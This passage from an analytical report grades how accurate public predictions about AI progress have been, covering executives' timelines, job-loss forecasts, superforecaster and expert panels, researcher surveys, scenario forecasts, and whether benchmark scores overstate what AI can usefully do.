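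Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was already less definite than this at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would come in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80% confident. That range runs from March 2027, just as the company's official window is closing, to March 2029. When he spoke to Patel in early 2026, he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He was most confident about coding, because a computer can check the result, and thought AI would do it from start to finish in one or two years. He was less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

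The record so far fits that distinction. Leaders' predicted dates have been most accurate for code and mathematics, two fields in which an AI system can practise on problems with checkable answers.

The deadline for an older Amodei prediction has passed. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus recalls Amodei saying on a podcast in August 2023 that AGI would come in two to three years, so by August 2026 at the latest. Marcus argues that the prediction could be counted as correct only by drastically redefining AGI. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman, who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, would presumably say that Amodei was almost exactly right. Amodei told Patel that AI had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". On a prediction of two to three years, an error of that size could nearly double the wait.

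Sam Altman's dates are looser. In September 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that do things people can't, according to Fortune. He also said it was very plausible that "in another couple of years" AI would make discoveries that people couldn't make alone, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. But in a September 2026 remark reproduced by Marcus, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought we were on a short-term path to superintelligence. He may now mean something more advanced by the word. Either way, his statements from 2025 are better evidence of what he predicted then than his later recollection.

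### Agents and jobs

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. His prediction was about capability, but people remember it as a prediction about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger lists it under "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed in 2021.

The number of radiologists clearly has not fallen. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, lists radiologists and call-centre workers among the occupations that looked vulnerable to AI but have held steady or grown. Slok argues that when each scan or call becomes cheaper, people ask for more of them. Hinton's claim that AI would "do better than radiologists" is harder to judge, because it could mean spotting a tumour on a scan or doing everything a radiologist does in a day. On either reading, the claim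 was about what software could do, and did not give hospitals the jobs forecast they needed.

Altman suggested in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed too. That seems harsh for software companies, since agents were writing a large share of Anthropic's code by the end of the year, but fair for most other offices. Altman only said it might happen, though, so AI Forecast Ledger graded a firmer claim than he made.

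Mark Zuckerberg's prediction was more modest and more precise than Amodei's. In 2025 he guessed that "in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI work, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. "Most" means more than half, far below Amodei's 90%, and Zuckerberg named the company and the project. Taylor lists his prediction among those for 2026. Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading AI company could have reached this level in time, but only Meta has the figures to show whether it did.

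Suleyman's claim that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months can't be settled yet. Rogelberg reported it in May 2026, so the deadline comes no later than November 2027. The claim is about what AI will be able to do, but office workers will probably take it as a prediction of job losses. Suleyman could say he was right if AI can do most office tasks in 2027, even if companies take another decade to reorganise.

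**Half of entry-level jobs.** In the best-known jobs forecast, Amodei said in spring 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period ends in spring 2030, but because he said "could", he can defend the forecast even if the jobs still exist then. Rogelberg describes the claim as being about 50% of white-collar jobs, which is many more people. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz kept the words "entry level" when he put the claim to Amodei in July 2025, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025).

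Rogelberg's article quotes Amodei as saying that once AI takes over 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10%" that is left. He expects that 10% to expand until it fills the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. The article presents him as admitting in May 2026 that he had been wrong, as Altman did, but he doesn't admit that in the quotation.

He had said much the same before. In March 2025 he expected productivity to rise while people still had "small pieces" of the work to do, but thought AI would eventually do those too. In October 2025 he said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code needs just as many engineers, or more. In early 2026 he told Patel that a 90% drop in demand for software engineers "will happen", but later. He may still be making the same forecast, though with a very different emphasis.

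The two versions can even describe the same technology. If people still do a share *h* of the work behind each product, and customers buy *D* times as much as before, then

jobs after / jobs before = *h* × *D*

If AI does 90% of the work, *h* is 0.1. Customers then have to buy ten times as much for every job to survive. If they buy five times as much, half the jobs disappear, and if they buy twice as much, 80% do. A forecaster who knew what AI will be able to do in 2030 would still need to know *D*, and running an AI company gives no special insight into how many more legal contracts or tax returns customers will buy. The formula also treats all workers alike. If the remaining 10% of the work needs experience, beginners could lose their jobs while their managers become busier.

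The evidence so far shows little effect on jobs. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which has found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from the most exposed jobs stay unemployed. Those figures cover workers of all ages and could miss a fall in graduate hiring, which is what Amodei was talking about. Layoffs at technology companies passed 115,000 by late May 2026, close to the 124,000 for all of 2025. Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that gave AI as a reason, but a company that wants to cut costs has an incentive to give that reason. Marcus quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that some employers are adding staff again because AI turned out to be costly or limited.

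**Why use lags behind capability.** Patel and Amodei disagree about how to interpret a delay between what AI models can do and how widely they are used. Amodei sets out a series of milestones: AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of today's software engineering tasks, then all of them, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. He thinks AI is moving through these milestones very fast. He also thinks models are spreading through the economy fast, but later than their capabilities improve. A large food company adopts a coding tool many months after a start-up does because it has to involve its lawyers, check security and provide access for thousands of people.

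Patel calls this explanation "cope". Companies hire people all the time, even though new employees take months to learn the business and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and the company can copy an AI it already trusts. If AI could do the work, he argues, it should spread more easily than new employees do. He also doesn't see the flood of new software he would expect if programmers had become far more productive. He points out that compilers, which turn programmers' instructions into code a machine can run, have written "all the lines of software" for decades.

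The disagreement affects how we should score a missed jobs prediction. If Amodei is right, the forecaster understood the technology but misjudged lawyers and managers. If Patel is right, the slow uptake is evidence that the models can't yet do what their makers claim. Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, so customers do find its products useful, but they can pay for a useful assistant without replacing anyone.

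### "Mostly overestimated" or only slightly early

Taylor and Todd, who have both looked back over recent predictions, seem to reach opposite conclusions. Taylor writes that the predictions she evaluated about 2025 "mostly overestimate AI capabilities advances". Todd finds that almost everybody underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

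Taylor and Todd looked at different people. Taylor graded eleven predictions about 2025, and eight were overestimates. Only two of those eight, Musk's and Amodei's, came from heads of major AI companies. Several came from pseudonymous accounts, including a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive things. Todd's finding that most people underestimated AI is based largely on experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answered set questions whether or not they had anything exciting to say.

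AI Forecast Ledger's sample of predictions is even more selective than Taylor's. It logs "the loudest public predictions", so its 20% hit rate can't be generalized to AI leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

The two reviewers also scored predictions differently. Taylor checked whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd measured how late it was. For example, in 2024 a forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false at the end of that year. Nine months later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one with a newer model. By Todd's standard, the forecaster's date was only slightly too early, for a result most researchers had thought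 was decades away.

On company leaders, then, the two hardly disagree. A prediction of six months that takes 18 is a miss for Taylor and fits Todd's rule. The rule corresponds to a lateness ratio between 1 and 3, and we can apply it to the claims in this section:

| Prediction | Time allowed | Time taken by December 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, AI mathematicians | 12 months | About 14, if the results hold up | 1.2 |
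| Amodei, 90% of code, counting only Anthropic | 6 months | 7 by his account, perhaps over 14 | 1.2 to over 2.3 |
| Amodei, AGI | 36 months | At least 40, unless it has arrived | At least 1.1 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | At least 32 | At least 1.5 |
| Hinton, radiologists obsolete | 5 years | At least 10 | At least 2 |

Every ratio is compatible with the rule, but this supports the rule less than it seems to, because three of the five predictions haven't come true on most readings and their ratios can only rise. Musk's prediction wouldn't break the rule until the middle of 2029, and Hinton's wouldn't until 2031. Todd gave the rule for predictions about six months ahead, so applying it to five-year predictions would require more evidence.

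Todd also looked back on an unusually good period for optimists. He explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Because it did, a leader who had simply assumed so would look well informed in October 2026, even without special knowledge. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same statements would look like Musk's about cars. Leaders are also in the sample because their companies grew. Amodei says that in 2019 he gave his bet on larger models about an even chance of being right. If it had failed, hardly anyone would be checking his predictions today.

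Their conclusions also depend on what each of them counts. Todd relies heavily on benchmark scores, revenue and mathematics, where AI beat expectations, and he agrees that large effects on employment haven't appeared. Naam's internal data suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the conclusion that critics underrated progress, although he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

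When an executive says a model will write better code or prove harder theorems in six months, listeners can reasonably apply Todd's rule and expect it within 18 months. The rule doesn't help with predictions about losing "half of entry-level jobs", because no forecast of large job losses has come true yet, even late, so there is no record for estimating how much time to add.

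## The record of surveys, forecasting panels and scenario writers

A forecast of "12.7%" is easier to grade than an executive's statement about "most of the code". Surveys and forecasting panels also put the same questions to everyone and keep all the answers, so the record includes people with unremarkable expectations. These forecasts can still be biased, with most events happening earlier than the median forecast or most happening later. They can also be overconfident, with ranges so narrow that results often fall outside them. A panel whose median is much too low may still have given a high result a reasonable probability.

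### Benchmark scores mostly beat the forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They had to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

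| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics, without multiple choice | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

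The best MATH score had been 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, and even that had surprised Steinhardt as too bold. (The 50.3% result came out on the very day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier.)

Steinhardt doubted that the forecasters had simply been lazy. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

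The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger test in 2022. It brought 169 superforecasters and domain experts together to forecast threats to humanity, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened in AI:

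| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so this miss alone proves little, but both groups also thought the other three outcomes unlikely.

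The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. Most of its questions are still open, but several forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: original problems that take a mathematician hours or days | 32% by the end of 2026, from Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel | 94% in September 2026 |
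| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section: difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, the median expert | At least 33%, or 53% by Todd's account |
| METR's 80% time horizon: the length of software task, in skilled human time, that AI completes four times out of five | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) and 3 (public) by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

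Todd gives the figures for FrontierMath and revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the programming forecast, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the time horizons.

The time-horizon forecast became outdated fastest. When that survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon was 1.5 hours, so an expert who forecast 3.4 hours by December expected it to double about every seven months. The best horizon doubled before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even if the horizon now doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours around September 2027.

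The programming result is less reliable. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had 15 problems, so the 33% score means OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Just before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Luck on a single problem can move the score by almost seven points. The problems also change over time, which may be why Todd's figure is higher.

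FrontierMath also changed in June 2026, when its makers corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If some of those errors were wrong official answers, models had been losing marks for correct solutions, and part of the rise in scores from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% came from the corrections. The corrections can't explain most of that 54-point rise unless a very large share of the official answers had been wrong.

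### Forecasts that were too fast

Some benchmark forecasts were too high. In early 2025, the median forecast of the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 66%. The actual score was 40%, below the middle half of their distribution, which began at 52%. Nine months later the score was 94%, so this miss alone does not show that forecasters overrate AI.

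Respondents to a survey by the AI Digest website also slightly overestimated AI progress in 2025. They predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI to fix, but the best system reached 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most predictions in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* were too optimistic as well.

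In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for an earlier Metaculus tournament, with horizons from six months to over six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers (Open Philanthropy (2023)). According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, the forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, though chance could explain that difference.

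Forecasters didn't underestimate everything related to AI, and they aren't pessimistic about technology in general. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million.

### Why low scores are hard to extrapolate

Todd attributes some of his own errors to the shape of the curve. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

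Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it helps to follow the odds instead, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. If a system starts at 1% and its odds grow tenfold every year, its scores will be 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will predict 17% for the third year, which is 33 points too low, even though the odds grew at a steady rate.

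Progress on real benchmarks is less regular. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in the contest's first year and to 69.6% in the second. The odds of a correct answer thus grew almost fourteenfold in the first year but only slightly more than doubled in the second. A forecaster who expected another such leap after the first year could easily have overshot.

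Another problem with Todd's forecasts from early 2025 was that he often put them halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. This was still a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, since the same forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed.

### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, though the dates in his table suggest they were too late on at least seven. Only one result fell outside their range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by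 then have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. They correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write a passable high-school history essay.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and 740 researchers, most of them new. By the time Alexander graded this survey, nine milestones had happened. All nine came earlier than the researchers' median date, and eight were outside their range.

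The count of nine early milestones and none late doesn't show that the forecasts were poor. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so any milestone AI had reached by 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet count as late. Some of the nine also weren't really forecasts. For example, a program had already beaten champion poker players in 2019, but researchers who may not have heard of it predicted 2027.

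The ranges are better evidence. Of the 29 milestones that AI had not reached by 2021, at least five came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. If the panel were well calibrated, only about three of the 29 would ever arrive that early, and most of those would arrive after 2023. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, was responsible for most of these surprises. The researchers had expected the five milestones it reached to take between four and ten years. Because a single product reached all five, they are closer to one large mistake than to five independent ones.

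Alexander suspects that the 2016 survey's accuracy was partly luck. Between the two surveys, six years passed and the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That shift is halfway between what we would see if researchers kept to a fixed date (no shift) and if they always predicted the same wait (six years). In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and moderately hard ones five to ten. If people answer "about seven years" whenever a task sounds hard but feasible, they will look very accurate if they happen to be asked seven years before it is achieved.

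Other answers also suggest that many researchers were improvising. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of learning to classify images said 2020, while those asked how likely this was by 2026 said 50%. In 2022, the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Their median date for AI that proves theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Todd reports that when over 1,000 researchers were asked in December 2024 about AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, their median date was about 2054. The LEAP experts were less pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives their median forecast as a 60% chance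 that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's solution from September 2026 holds up, it came 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### How often results fell outside the range

We can check the ranges directly for a few groups. If they are 90% ranges, about one result in ten should fall outside.

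| Forecasts | Results outside the range |
|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | 2 of 4 |
| Hypermind, for June 2023 | 1 of 2 |
| Steinhardt's own, for June 2023 | 0 of 2 |
| Researchers in 2016, graded about 2023 | 1 of 32 milestones |
| Researchers in 2022, graded about 2023 | 8 of 32 milestones, some of which AI had already reached |
| Todd's panel forecasts | 2 of 5 |

The counts are small, but most of the proportions are well above one in ten. Todd's two misses, Hypermind's three and the 2022 survey's eight were all much too slow, while the single miss in 2016 was too fast. The two rows for researchers will change as more forecast dates pass.

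Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter in 2022, which partly explains why their forecasts missed. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have covered the MMLU result without the limit. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. He thinks practice in calibration helped, because most novices don't realise how wide a 95% range has to be, but he acknowledges that two questions can't establish this.

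Sometimes overconfidence is visible before anybody knows the answer. Nicholas Carlini's questionnaire asked readers for a 90% range for the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest by 2027. Readers could have made certain they were right by answering "0% to 100%". *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) found that their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

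A well-calibrated group could look overconfident on a single question, since everyone may share the same bad information. But Carlini saw overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected mass unemployment and among those who thought AI was a fad. He couldn't yet grade the answers themselves.

One expert's range also leaves out the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that across the panel's questions, about half the total variation came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. If they measured variation as variance, a distribution that combines the whole panel is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's. A newspaper that reports only one expert's range, even a careful one, will therefore make the future look more certain than the profession thinks it is.

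### Which forecasters came closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but were still too slow.

The older evidence mostly agrees about superforecasters. Steinhardt ranked the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023 and put himself and Metaculus joint first, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because many had not heard of the system that reached 50% at the end of June 2022. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard of it.

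Public panels will always lack some of what people at the AI laboratories know. One forecaster declined to answer the MMLU question in both contests because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. He was following his obligations, but his absence made the crowd's forecast worse.

The superforecasters' disadvantage was specific to AI. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

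Metaculus has also done worse on AI than on other subjects. About 70% of its forecasts in the tournament that began in 2019 were better than a guess with maximum uncertainty. But their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities or dates (higher is better). The AI questions may just have been harder.

Superforecasters have since caught up. In spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for the eight-hour time horizon. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Anybody who discounts superforecasters on AI because of their record from 2022 may be adjusting for an error the superforecasters have already fixed.

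### Grading a scenario and a yearly list

*AI 2027* makes many connected predictions, so the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, grades the scenario's pace instead of a single date. The group estimated that AI progressed at about 65% of the scenario's speed in 2025. Todd gives a later estimate of 70–90% and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it puts in April 2027, two years after publication, would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 70–90%, the event would arrive between June 2027 and February 2028. Across the full range of 65–90%, the lateness ratio is 1.1 to 1.5. Its writers had presented the scenario as faster than most of the possibilities they foresaw, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they expected.

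Progress on individual measures can differ widely from the average pace. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion. A reader commenting on the group's blog in early 2026 argued that 65% was too low for commercial progress but refused to go as high as 80% because the coding benchmarks had become unreliable. The result depends on how much weight the graders give each measure, and the graders also wrote the scenario.

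The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions in its record, made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report (2026)). The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count in full.

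We can't tell whether 48% is good, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. The editors fairly argue that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing, and that predicting "nothing unusual" would have scored better and told readers less. But without probabilities, they can't show that they knew which of their predictions were unlikely to come true.

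The State of AI Report graded its own ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Self-grading matters most for the partial hits. The editors gave one to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in November 2026, even though the elections hadn't taken place yet. They marked another prediction, that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard, as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on one list, for web development. Their published explanation shows that it didn't lead overall. Because the reasons are published, a stricter reader can at least grade the predictions again.

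The editors say that most of their wrong predictions were wrong about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Companies announce products in advance more often than governments announce disputes, and the editors' predictions up to 2024 scored 75% for what the industry would do but only 38% each for investment and geopolitics, counting partial hits as half.

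### The sceptics' record

Rodney Brooks's yearly grading of his 2018 predictions is the clearest public record of any prominent sceptic. After the first year he marked five dates right and none wrong. But 17 of his 18 predictions about cars gave only an earliest date or said "not in my lifetime", so only an early arrival could refute them.

Some developments have come earlier than predicted. Brooks did not expect a driverless taxi service to let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted part of one major US city, before 2032. Waymo appears to have done this years earlier. Brooks has a possible defence, because his rule excludes cars that a person operates remotely, and companies have remote staff who help vehicles that get stuck. He could be judged far too pessimistic or still right, depending on how much help counts as "operating".

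He was closer on chatbots. In 2018 he predicted that an agent that remembers a long conversation and doesn't fall into obvious patterns would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023, with products in 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, though its first version might not have met his conditions. Most of his predictions about robots are still open. He expects a robot that can find its way around almost any American home to be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026 and to become affordable no earlier than 2035.

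Gary Marcus's record is also mixed. He was right to doubt Musk's date for AI smarter than any human, but he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI mathematicians, which now looks nearly right. Both sceptics have been most accurate about claims that AI would match all human abilities and about machines that must work in the physical world.

### Jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment and economic growth have been more accurate than forecasts of its benchmark scores. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on either employment or growth by now, and there hasn't been one. In contrast, people underestimated the score on the FrontierMath benchmark by tens of points.

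The panel underestimated how much people would use AI. Most of its members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Revenue was also higher than expected. Both results are compatible with little change in the wider economy, because revenue of $100 billion a year is roughly 0.1% of world output.

A forecast that little will change is easy to get right for a few years, whatever the forecaster knows. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason. The institute found that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such a forecast, like "not this year" for driverless cars, is right each year until a major change happens.

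The panel's forecasts of junior hiring show how this can mislead. At 15 top technology companies, people with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and in 2023, but only about 7% in late 2025. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7% until 2040, which is a forecast of no change, but from a level that has already halved. Some panelists attributed the low figure to AI and others to the wider economy, so people can give the same forecast while disagreeing about what AI is doing.

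The panel expects AI's effects to grow. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% chance that it will be greater. Their median date for AGI is 2050, on a demanding definition. To qualify, AI must beat professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

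Even "2050" leaves out a condition. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. They put 75% on 2065 or earlier under the same condition. Multiplying by 80% and interpolating gives an unconditional median of about 2057. (This is rough, because medians of many people's answers don't combine exactly.)

The question is also about what the panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. After readers objected to such wording, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced it, because a question about how people would later judge a scenario does not directly estimate the scenario's probability.

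We also can't use forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions to judge these distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of long-run risks. One of the tournament's questions will provide a better test in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

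### Whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do

AI's limited effect on the economy suggests an objection to most of this record. Forecasters may have misjudged test scores but still been right about AI's progress, because the scores rise without much improvement in useful work. A forecaster who predicted a score of 14% on a programming test, when the result was 33%, was still wrong about the test, but people who hear forecasts mostly want to know how much useful work AI will be able to do.

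Software provides the most direct evidence. The reader who disputed the grading of *AI 2027* cited a METR study in which software maintainers reviewed AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when measured by the maintainers' judgments instead of the tests. OpenAI has also said that models had seen some of the benchmark's solutions during training and that some of its tests were faulty.

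If that sixfold gap stays constant, it affects forecast dates less than it seems to. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every six months, the horizon judged by reviewers would reach today's automatic-test level in about sixteen months. If the gap grows, forecasts could be off by much more. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with AI companies' internal use suggests that it has been growing, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026.

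The evidence from mathematics points the other way. Todd had expected AI to find it much harder to produce new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers, which was one reason he gave a Millennium problem such low odds. Within weeks of the 94% score on FrontierMath, OpenAI's models had reportedly solved hundreds of open problems. Even in mathematics, though, whether a problem counts as "solved" can be disputed. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). After the summer's results, the forecaster thought the prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

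Revenue is a useful check because companies can't raise it by training on a test. It grew faster than superforecasters expected, so customers evidently valued AI more than the forecasters thought they would.
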